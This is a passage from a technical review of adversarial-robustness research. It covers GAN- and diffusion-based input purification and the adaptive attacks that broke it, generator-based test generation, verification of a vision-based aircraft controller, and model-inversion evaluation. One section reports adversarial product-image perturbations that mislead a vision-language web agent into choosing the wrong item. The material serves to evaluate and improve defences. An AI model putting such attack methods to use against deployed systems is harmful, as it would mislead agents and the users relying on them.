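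"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" first tested Defense-GAN on MNIST by assuming a perfect projector and searching the generator's range for images that were close to a real digit but that the classifier mislabelled. The search always succeeded. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average change of about 1.5, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Even with a perfect projector, it took only about 2.1.

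These images did not fool the actual Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them away from where the attacker had put them. A second attack, designed for the imperfect projection, reduced accuracy to 55%. Jalal and colleagues later reduced it to 3% with the same limit on the size of the change and the same defence settings, including 20,000 search steps. With the original 200 steps, accuracy fell to 5%. The Defense-GAN paper had claimed about 96%.

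These attacks on the full defence could make large changes, up to a distance of about 4.0, which is equivalent to switching 16 pixels from black to white. The figures of 3% and 55% therefore apply to an attacker who may make clearly visible changes, and they don't measure how accurate Defense-GAN would be against smaller changes.

The first version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas and colleagues, December 2017) presented projection as a step that makes classifiers robust. The 2019 version (Jalal and colleagues) calls this defence ineffective and reports an attack that reduces its accuracy to 0%.

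### Training on generated adversarial examples

Jalal and colleagues propose using the generator to train the classifier rather than to repair its inputs. Ordinary adversarial training alters real training images so that the classifier errs, then trains it on the results. To this, Jalal and colleagues add pairs of generated images that are close together but receive different outputs, and train the classifier to treat the two alike. They find these pairs by searching over latent vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than the images. For MNIST, they used a VAE as the generator and alternated between five passes through the altered real images and one batch of 50 generated pairs.

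The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a more recent variant. It shows each method's accuracy on MNIST test images under a standard gradient-based attack with full access to the classifier.

| Largest change allowed | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

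The last column is suspiciously flat. When the limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two classifiers lost 14 and 22 percentage points, but this one lost only 1, although it was trained only on changes of up to 1.5. Jalal and colleagues present this as a strength. According to Athalye and colleagues, however, a much larger limit should make an attack much more successful, and when it does not, the defence may be obfuscating gradients. An attack designed for this classifier would be a better test. The comparison also stops at 2.5, whereas Jalal and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4.0 against Defense-GAN.

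A sound argument supports training on generated pairs. Suppose an attack moves a real image by a distance ε, and the original and altered images each lie within η of their projections. By the triangle inequality, the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier gives nearly the same output for any two generated images within that distance of each other, the attack cannot change its output much, even if the projection is imperfect.

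But a continuous generator with a connected latent space cannot fully meet this condition if the classifier has to give definite labels. As the latent vector moves from one that produces a 2 to one that produces an 8, the label has to change somewhere, and two almost identical images on either side of that border will have different labels. Training can at most make the classifier's confidence change gradually, so that it assigns low confidence to the images in between.

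Their results on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, are consistent with this. The classifier labelled faces as male or female. Before training, 57% of the valid pairs found by the search received different labels, and the images often combined features of both classes. After training, 22% still received different labels, but the average difference between the classifier's outputs, measured by KL divergence, had fallen from 2.47 to 0.08. The images found before training did not fool the complete defence, which includes the projection step. Jalal and colleagues attribute this to imperfect projection.

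Poor generators limit this method too. If real images lie far from the generator's range, η must be large, which forces the classifier to treat quite different images alike. Jalal and colleagues also warn that with too many generated pairs, the classifier can fit artefacts of the generator and guess at random.

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Chellappa, Feizi and others, continued this line of work on photographs. Chellappa was also an author of Defense-GAN. Ordinary adversarial training often lowers accuracy on normal images and protects poorly against new kinds of attack, so the researchers tested whether knowledge of the manifold helps. They projected ImageNet photographs onto the range of a StyleGAN, a type of GAN, and used the projected images as a new dataset. The results describe a best case, because the generator's range contains every image in this dataset, which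 is not true of ordinary photographs. Other researchers still repaired inputs but replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, as the next section explains.

### How far topology explains the failures

Athalye and colleagues found mislabelled images in the generator's range, but did not test whether those images were also on the manifold of real digits. A mislabelled image halfway between a 4 and a 9 would support the topological explanation, because a generator that left the gap empty could not have produced it. If the image is a clear 4, the classifier is at fault, and a better generator would not help. Having people label the images without knowing their origin could give an estimate of how common each case is.

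PixelDefend's failure is evidence that these defences can break for reasons other than a connected latent space. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, which samples each pixel from a discrete set of values and does not map a connected latent space continuously onto images, so its design does not force it to fill the space between two classes. It may still assign too much density to unrealistic images, but this does not follow from the connectedness argument.

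The size of the attack also matters, because a perfect projector is guaranteed to return a point of the correct class only if the classes are more than twice the attack's maximum distance apart. At a limit of 4.0, they would have to be more than 8 apart, which is the distance produced by switching 64 pixels from black to white. Some digits are probably closer than that, since a handwritten 1 and a 7 can differ by one short stroke. For those digits, an attack of this size could succeed even if the generator, search and classifier were all perfect.

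A direct test would compare two image generators that differ only in whether they fill the gaps. Both would use the same search, starting points and penalty, and would face adaptive attacks. Jang and colleagues cite the earlier attacks as evidence that these defences remain vulnerable, but did not repeat any of them against a class-aware generator.

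## Does purification with diffusion models hold up better?

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a suspicious input, then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. It looked much stronger than Defense-GAN at first, but better attacks have since removed most of its reported robustness. Weili Nie and colleagues, who introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022, reported 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the defence and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 46% with a stronger attack. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reduced it to 17% under a stricter rule for counting failures. It also disputes the claim that DiffPure is robust because the diffusion model projects inputs back onto the data manifold.

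### Adding noise, then removing it

DiffPure does not search a latent space. It mixes the input x with Gaussian noise ε, up to a chosen time t*:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.

The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases. The diffusion model then runs its usual denoising steps from t* back to 0, and the classifier labels the result. A larger t* adds more noise, which hides more of the attack but also more of the image. Li and colleagues found that increasing t* steadily raised robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images.

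At DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The noisy image still contains a clear trace of the attack, because the attack acts on all 3,072 values at once. A full-size change has a length of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 levels, whereas the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 43. The defence therefore works only if the denoiser removes this trace.

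### What a correct score would guarantee

The theoretical argument for DiffPure is that the denoiser should remove such traces because natural images don't contain them. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula by Chaowei Xiao and others for the probability density of an output x̂:

density of x̂ given x ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α))),

where p is the density of natural images. This is Bayes' rule. A clean image x̂ is a likely source of the noisy one if it is common in nature and close to what the denoiser received. (Strictly, x should be the noisy image divided by √α, not the attacker's original input, but the factor p(x̂) is the same in both cases.)

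Kassis and colleagues summarise the claim as exponential suppression of outputs that are both adversarial and off the manifold. However, the exponential factor penalises only distance from the input. An off-manifold point right next to the input receives almost no penalty, so only the factor p(x̂) keeps the denoiser from returning it.

The formula requires the denoiser to match the true score at every noise level. Trained networks learn a smoother score, which causes mode interpolation. No real model therefore fully meets the requirement, and an attacker can look for inputs where the error is largest.

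Even a perfect denoiser would not guarantee the right label. Suppose the data are the two numbers −1 and 1, equally common and of different classes, and α is 0.9. An attacker moves an input from 1 to 0.2. The added noise often carries it below zero, where the denoiser usually returns −1. The output is −1 in about 28% of runs, compared with about 0.2% for the unaltered input. Every output is a real data point, so the defence fails without producing any off-manifold sample.

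### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kassis and colleagues claim to refute the projection argument. According to their Theorem 3.1, an attack that follows exact gradients through the purifier changes the denoiser's effective parameters and makes it generate adversarial images. They conclude that such attacks target the denoiser instead of the classifier.

The proof starts from the chance of a wrong label, averaged over all the paths that denoising can take:

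Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong label | x̂) · p(path | x) d(path).

Here x̂ is the image at the end of the path. The classifier's decision on a fixed x̂ does not depend on the attacker's input x, so changing x affects Q only through the probabilities of the paths. The gradient of Q can then be written as an average over random runs of the purifier. An attacker can estimate this average from N runs, and the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

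If the networks are smooth, these steps prove that exact gradients, averaged over enough runs, point in the direction that most increases the overall failure rate. An attacker therefore doesn't need special techniques for diffusion models. The theorem doesn't show how far the failure rate can rise within the attacker's limits.

The claim about parameters is an interpretation, since the denoiser's weights never change during the attack. Kassis and colleagues write them as θ(x) to show that the network's behaviour depends on its input, but this is true of any function. The same derivation works for a defence that adds random noise to the image and has no denoiser at all, so the argument cannot establish a weakness specific to diffusion models.

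The proof also does not show that the attack works without exploiting the classifier. In the rewritten form, the gradient passes through both the classifier and the denoiser. Because the two forms are equal, choosing one over the other can't show which network causes the failure.

The theorem also applies to the perfect denoiser in the two-number example, where the attack only changes how often each real data point appears. It therefore does not show that the outputs leave the manifold either, so the case against DiffPure depends on the experiments.

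### How the counting rule changes the result

The experiments used 256 CIFAR-10 test images. Kassis and colleagues first corrected errors in how earlier attack software computed gradients. In some cases, rounding had made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. Kaibo Wang and colleagues, who developed an attack called DiffHammer in 2024, had measured 36.91% accuracy for DiffPure under a standard attack. The corrected attack reduced this to 17.19% under the same counting rule.

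The table gives the share of attacked images that the system still classified correctly. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that uses the input to guide denoising.

| Limit on the attack | When the attack succeeds | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value changes by at most 8/255 | Any of 10 purifications gets a wrong label | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Each value changes by at most 8/255 | The majority label of 10 purifications is wrong | 39.45% | 16.80% |
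| Perceptual distance of at most 0.05 | The majority label of 128 purifications is wrong | 3.13% | 0.39% |

The last row is for a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. With a smaller classifier, the results were 2.73% for DiffPure and 0% for GDMP.

These percentages measure different things, so they can differ even when the input and the defence are the same. In the two-number example, each purification of the altered input fails 28% of the time. A single purification therefore gives the right answer 72% of the time, but ten purifications are all right only 4% of the time. A majority vote over ten is right 88% of the time, wrong 4% of the time and tied otherwise.

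The right rule depends on the system. Counting any failure suits a spam filter, where an attacker can resubmit the same image until it gets through. A majority vote is itself a stronger defence, but it requires running the purifier many times. Most earlier studies purified the final attacked image once, which measures a single random outcome. With one purification and only 10 attack steps, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% for DiffPure.

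The low-frequency attack also limits perceptual distance instead of the change to each pixel. Perceptual distance compares two images by their features inside a neural network, and it allows a smooth change to alter individual pixels by more than 8/255. The drop from 39.45% to 3.13% shows that robustness to small pixel changes did not extend to changes that were small by a perceptual measure. It does not show which attack is stronger under the same limit.

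With 256 images, the 95% confidence interval for DiffPure's 17.19% accuracy runs from about 13% to 22%. This uncertainty matters in a dispute about DiffHammer, an attack designed on the assumption that only some denoising paths are vulnerable and the others give misleading gradients. Kassis and colleagues argue that their theorem contradicts this assumption. But with corrected gradients, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16% under the any-of-ten rule, which is 18 fewer correct images than under the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to random variation, but two equally strong attacks, tested independently, would differ this much only about 2% of the time. Against GDMP with a majority vote, the standard attack was clearly better, reducing accuracy to 16.80%, compared with 25.39% for DiffHammer.

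MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its original evaluation reported accuracies above 92%, but Kassis and colleagues found that the attack it used had missed the gradients that pass through the guidance. When they included these gradients, accuracy fell to 26–28% under a majority vote of 128.

### Randomness instead of projection

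In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for the robustness that DiffPure does have. An attacker must choose the altered image before the purifier draws its noise, and the best change depends on that draw. An attacker who averages over many draws finds a change that works moderately well for most of them but is not the best for any one.

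One experiment varied how much the attacker knew about the noise used in two purifiers. The first added fresh noise at every denoising step, and the second added noise only at the start. Under an ordinary attack, accuracy was 47% with the first and 42% with the second. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept a significant part and lost most of it only when the attacker knew every random draw. This is evidence against the explanation that the starting noise protects the classifier by washing out the attack, because revealing that noise should then have affected both purifiers alike.

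This is good evidence that the denoiser removes attacks poorly and that the unpredictability of the noise provides much of the protection. It also helps explain why averaging exact gradients over more runs made attacks stronger. Outside an experiment, an attacker would know the noise only if the system leaked or reused its random seed.

But the experiment does not show that the outputs are unrealistic. In the two-number example, an attacker who knows the noise only has to push the noisy value below zero. A perfect denoiser that adds no further noise then returns −1, a real data point of the wrong class.

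### Certified smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses the same ingredients to provide a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many noisy copies of the input, denoises and classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The guarantee holds for any denoiser, including one with an inaccurate score or off-manifold outputs, because its proof depends only on the added noise.

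The guaranteed distance is small. DiffPure's noise of 43 levels corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee the label against changes of length 0.5, the probability p that the purifier gives that label must be at least 0.9984. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 4,200 noisy copies of a single image, all of which must receive the same label. An attacker who may change every value by 8/255 can produce a change of length 1.74. To guarantee the label against a change that large, the purifier must give a different label no more than about once in 10²⁴ runs.

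More noise extends the guaranteed distance but destroys more of the image. Kassis and colleagues exclude certified methods from their tests because the guaranteed distances are small and each input needs thousands of samples. They also point out that an attack can exceed the guaranteed distance and still be imperceptible. Their results therefore do not contradict the certificates.

### Training the denoiser on attacks

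DiffPure's denoiser was trained only on noisy natural images. Li and colleagues argue that noisy adversarial images remain noticeably different from these, so the denoiser is used on unfamiliar data. Their method, ADBM, trains the denoiser to recover the clean original from a noisy adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, ADBM was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure under adaptive attacks. DiffPure's accuracy in their main test was 45.8%, so a gain of this size would still leave about half of the attacked images misclassified.

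A similar training method by Liu and colleagues, called ADDT, raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.96% to 62.11% under a 20-step attack, and from 48.93% to 55.76% under a 200-step attack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy under the 200-step attack rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models also kept significantly more accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, which suggests that the training helped the models remove attacks and did not merely make the gradients noisier.

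Kassis and colleagues compare their own result of 48.05% with a previous DiffPure result of 62.11%. The 62.11% figure matches the version of DiffPure with extra training. Compared with the 55.96% for ordinary DiffPure, their improvement is about 8 points instead of 14.

### TARO and the problem of incomplete gradients

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, purify an image by optimisation instead of a single pass through the denoiser. At each step, they add a little noise to the current image and denoise it, then do the same with more noise. The result from low noise, u_f, keeps fine details but may keep part of the attack. The result from high noise, u_c, removes more of the attack but loses detail. They then move the image towards

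u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

A γ between 0 and 1 blends the two results. The best value in the main test was 1.5, which goes beyond u_f and exaggerates the difference between them. At γ = 3, accuracy under attack fell from 87% to 56%, so the method needs careful tuning.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under three attacks. TARO-2 uses only an ordinary diffusion model, while TARO-2-AA adds a model of typical adversarial changes, trained on examples of attacks.

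| Attack | Images | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps with approximate gradients, at most 8/255 per value | Main test | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) through the full purifier | 128 | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| Low-frequency attack, perceptual limit | 64 | not reported | 90.10% |

TARO-2 lost 17 points when the attack followed the whole optimisation, so the approximate gradients had made it look stronger than it was. TARO-2-AA lost no points and also resisted the low-frequency attack, which reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to 0% in the same experiment. This is the best result for any purifier discussed here, but the defence's inventors reported it themselves, from tests on a small number of images.

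Wesego and Rooshenas themselves give a reason for caution. They re-tested CLIPure, another optimisation-based purifier, whose original evaluation had reported 91.1% accuracy without tracking how the optimisation steps depend on the input. When they restored this dependence, accuracy fell to 0%.

### Compression that invents realistic detail

If unrealistic outputs cause purifiers to fail, a purifier with more realistic outputs should be more robust. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image compression. Its defence compresses the input with a neural network, reconstructs it and classifies the result. Some compression models are trained only to stay close to the original, so their reconstructions are often blurry. Others are also trained to match the distribution of natural images, so they fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves.

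Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable setting for realism. A third comparison is between Hyperprior, a standard model, and HiFiC, its realistic counterpart. For each version, the table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet under the most effective attack tried.

| Compression model | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
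|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |

Greater realism helped in every comparison. The attacks used gradients from the compression model or from a second network trained to imitate it, and Räber and colleagues conclude that blocked gradients do not explain the difference. However, their attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, compared with 200 in the tests by Li and colleagues, and a longer attack might narrow the gap. Even the best model misclassified 61% of images at the smaller attack size.

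Realism could help for two reasons. Realistic reconstructions may keep the classifier on familiar data, which would support the manifold explanation. The invented detail may also cover up the attack, which could help even if the less realistic reconstructions were close enough to natural images not to confuse the classifier. Räber and colleagues suggest that both play a part, but comparing overall accuracy can't separate their effects.

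### Purifying what a computer-using agent sees

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on AI agents that read web pages as images. Each test page showed five products, and the agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose the one requested. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

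The main purifier, DC-4, applies more noise to the regions that receive most of the model's attention and less elsewhere. It runs the denoising network only four times. The table compares it with a stronger version, a diffusion purifier that adds the same noise everywhere, and JPEG compression. The first column of figures shows the accuracy lost on unaltered pages. The attacks covered 60 pages.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker adapts to the defence |
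|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Uniform noise | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |

Diffusion purifiers did much better than JPEG, but most of them lost about a third of their robust accuracy when the attacker adapted. The true figures may be lower, because the adaptive attack averaged over only two random draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. Lin and colleagues describe their adaptive results as upper bounds for this kind of reason.

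They also found a drawback that does not show up in tests on small photographs. DC-4's original design shrinks every input to 256 by 256 pixels. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. Processing the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points. DC-4 performed about as well without the extra noise in high-attention regions, so the noise added no clear robustness.

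### Were the failing outputs off the manifold?

A purifier can fail because it returns an off-manifold sample, a realistic image of another class, or a realistic image of the right class that the classifier gets wrong. All three failures produce a wrong label, which is what the experiments above count, so the results do not show how often the failures were off the manifold.

The comparison by Räber and colleagues comes closest, because it changes realism within a single model. But it relates the model's realism to its overall accuracy, and doesn't test whether the realism of each output predicts whether it fooled the classifier. Lin and colleagues found that a median of 91% of a low-frequency attack's energy remained in the altered photo after purification with DC-4, and 62% with a high level of uniform noise. This shows where the rest of the attack is, but not whether the purified photo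 resembles a natural one.

Attacks that transfer between purifiers provide indirect evidence. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks against one diffusion purifier and applied them unchanged to others. With a limit of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. A blurring filter has no learned score, so an attack that defeats both a filter and a diffusion model probably does not depend on one denoiser's particular errors. All the systems used the same classifier, which may partly explain the transfer, but the researchers argue that it is not the full explanation because attacks designed against weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion models. Transfer is not universal, since TARO-2-AA kept 94.7% accuracy on low-frequency attacks made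 against a DiffPure-style purifier.

Looking at the failed images would help, but might not settle whether they are off the manifold. An image with a faint trace of the attack can look natural and still have a very low true density, so whether it counts as off the manifold depends on the noise level in the definition. Data with a strict rule for validity, such as chessboards, would avoid this problem. One could train a purifier and a classifier on legal boards, attack them, and have software check whether each misclassified output is legal. If most were illegal, the denoiser would be leaving the manifold. If most were legal, preventing it from producing illegal boards would not fix most of the failures.

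## What goes wrong when security tests and audits search a generator?

A test or audit that searches a generator can mislead in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it reports a failure on an input that could never occur in use, which is caused by the generator's low precision. It gives false assurance when the generator's low recall leaves out real inputs on which the system fails, because the search cannot find those failures.

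### Two errors that can cancel out

Suppose 95% of the photographs a classifier receives show daytime scenes and 5% show night scenes. The classifier mislabels 1% of the daytime photographs and 20% of the night ones, so its true failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. An auditor estimates this rate by testing the classifier on random samples from a generator. The classifier gives an unintended label to half of the off-manifold samples, and the auditor counts each of these as a failure.

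| What the generator produces | Reported failure rate | False alarms among reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night scenes, all realistic | 1.95% | none |
| Day and night scenes, plus 2% off-manifold samples | 2.91% | 34% |
| Only day scenes, all realistic | 1.00% | none |
| Only day scenes, plus 2% off-manifold samples | 1.98% | 51% |

The last generator gives almost exactly the right failure rate, although half of the failures it finds are false alarms and it misses every failure that occurs at night. Comparing the reported rate with the rate in actual use would not reveal either error.

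Most testing tools search for failures instead of sampling at random, and the search tends to favour off-manifold points. The share of searches that end in a failure therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate. The share of reported failures that turn out to be real is more useful.

### Test images with the wrong label, or none

A test generator for an image classifier typically starts from an image with a known label, such as a 5. It alters the image until the classifier's answer changes, then reports a failure. This assumes the altered image still shows a 5.

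*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) checked this assumption for five tools. Two use generative models. Sinvad changes single coordinates of the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes activations in the generator's first layers. DLFuzz and DeepXplore alter pixels directly, and DeepJanus alters a digit's outline. Each tool produced 100 failures on each of two digit datasets, and every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 on ImageNet. The starting class was the digit 5 for the digit datasets and pizza for ImageNet.

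The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or marked it as outside the domain. An image counted as valid if both assigned it a class. The table compares the two generative tools with DLFuzz.

| Images | Tool | Valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Sinvad | 100% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% |
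| | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% |

On house numbers, most of Sinvad's images were recognisable digits, but 91% of these no longer showed a 5, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. If it was, the result is a false alarm. But a changed label is not evidence of an off-manifold sample, because a clear picture of a 1 can lie on the manifold.

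The validity figures leave out images that only one of the two assessors judged valid. For Sinvad on ImageNet, the assessors agreed on 10 of the 20 images and accepted 6 of those. That gives a validity of 60%, but the 6 images are only 30% of all 20. Leaving out the disputed images matters because people are likely to disagree about an image halfway between two classes.

The study also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a VAE on the classifier's training data and rejects images that the VAE reconstructs poorly. Their verdicts matched those of the human assessors 78% of the time on average, but both validators accepted all 26 images from the two generative tools that the assessors rejected. Riccio and Tonella explain that the ImageNet errors occurred because the VAE had learned low-level features general enough to reconstruct even a meaningless patchwork.

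The validators also rejected valid images. DeepJanus redrew house numbers as black-and-white shapes, and DAIV rejected all 76 on which the assessors agreed, including 46 that they had accepted. These shapes look very different from photographs of house numbers, so they are probably off the manifold despite being readable. Being recognisable to people is therefore a different criterion from being on the manifold, and the study established only the first. It attributes the invalid images from generative models to a lack of continuity in the latent space but does not test this. A continuous generator could produce them too, because it has to cross the gaps between classes.

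*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same genetic search to VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. It kept each latent coordinate within the range seen in training and used 364 human assessors. The table lists how many of the reported failures at the larger of two step sizes were valid and still showed the original class.

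| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Only 363 of the 1,104 reported failures, or 33%, passed both checks. The diffusion model did best on photographs of objects but worst on both kinds of digit. Smaller steps did not reliably help. For the diffusion model, they raised the share of failures that passed from 4% to 23% on house numbers but lowered it from 43% to 37% on CIFAR-10. Maryam and colleagues measured validity and labels by human judgement, not by distance from the manifold or by density.

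One way to get more valid images is to pull latent vectors towards their average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, replaced each latent vector w by

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average and ψ is between 0 and 1. On handwritten digits, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of images that people accepted from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25. It also reduced the diversity of the accepted images by about a fifth. The method therefore risks exchanging false alarms for false assurance, since some of the lost variety may contain real failures. On CIFAR-10 the number rose only from 13 to 17 of 25, which could be chance.

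Other recent tools try to improve realism by controlling the generator more closely. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) attaches an auxiliary network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network separately for each test until the image triggers the desired failure. Human raters found the results up to 90% more realistic than those of existing methods, but this relative measure does not give the share of reported failures that are real. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats a changed prediction as a signal rather than a confirmed error, but still relies on automated similarity measures to judge whether an image has kept its meaning.

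### A guarantee for an aircraft that sees generated images

Formal verification aims to prove that a system never fails within a defined set of inputs. For a controller that steers from camera images, that set is every image the camera could produce, which nobody knows how to define. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) instead used the set of images a GAN can generate.

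Their system steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The system then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced to 8 by 16 pixels.

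The generator takes the aircraft's true position and heading, plus two latent numbers between −1 and 1 for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Katz and colleagues joined it to the controller, which gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The verification had three steps:

1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
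3. Use a simple model of the aircraft's motion to find every cell it could reach next, and repeat.

A cell is safe if no path from it leads off the runway. The method certified every starting position on the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. When the initial heading error was below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reached a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stayed there.

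The proof guarantees that an aircraft that starts in a safe cell and obeys the motion model will stay on the runway, but only if every image the controller receives is one that the generator can produce for the aircraft's current position and heading. All the images the generator can produce form a set of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, so a real camera image will almost never be exactly in it. Strictly, the proof probably doesn't even cover the simulator images used for training.

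Off-manifold images cannot make this kind of proof wrong, because the proof has to cover every image in the generator's range. They only make the proof harder, and can prevent a cell that is safe in practice from being certified. Real images missing from the range are more dangerous, because the controller could fail on them and the proof would still hold.

The researchers found that latent vectors near the edge of the allowed square often produced images with artefacts, so they restricted both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the square, along with any realistic images that only that part could produce. They report that the restriction did not significantly worsen their measure of recall.

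That measure is the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, calculated with a verification solver. It revealed a serious fault in one of the researchers' two simplified generators, which seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would not have covered how the controller reacts to the dashes. The measure cannot detect that the generator is missing a kind of image if the training data is missing it too, and the researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

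A guarantee proved for generated images does not extend to a real image, even one close to a generated image. If a real image is 0.5 away from the nearest generated one, and the steering angle can change by up to 10 degrees per unit of distance, the steering angles for the two images could differ by up to 5 degrees. A proof for every image within 0.5 of a generated one would cover the real image. Katz and colleagues proposed combining generated variation with added noise in this way, but did not do so.

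The researchers discovered the artefacts when they analysed their first verification results, but they did not measure how many generated images were off the manifold. Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reported that there was still no established method for mathematically describing the wide range of real images a system might encounter. The paper identifies a GAN conditioned on the system's state as the state of the art.

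### Reconstructed faces that do not match the person

A model inversion attack tries to recover private training data from a trained model. If the model recognises faces, the attacker picks a person y from the training data and searches a generator for an image that the model confidently labels as y:

minimise −log P(y | G(w)) + λ · prior(w) over w.

Here w is the latent vector, P is the probability that the model assigns to y, and the last term favours images that are plausible under the generator. Privacy auditors use such attacks to measure how much a model reveals. They usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, also labels it as y.

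Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, replaced the second classifier with a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the person and asked whether all the images showed the same individual. They covered 27 combinations of attack, model and data, including these four:

| Attack and private data | Generator's training data | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | Classifier's successes that Gemini rejected |
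|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Photographs of faces (FFHQ) | 91.39% | 28.37% | 71% |
| IFGMI, FaceScrub | Faces in artworks (MetFaces) | 72.50% | 1.56% | 98% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 26% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | Photographs of faces (FFHQ) | 88.67% | 48.47% | 51% |

The last column follows from the published error rates. The headline result of Ho and colleagues is a false-positive rate of up to 99%, which means that the classifier accepted up to 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. It does not mean that 99% of the classifier's successes were false. The 99% comes from the third row, where Gemini accepted almost three quarters of all reconstructions.

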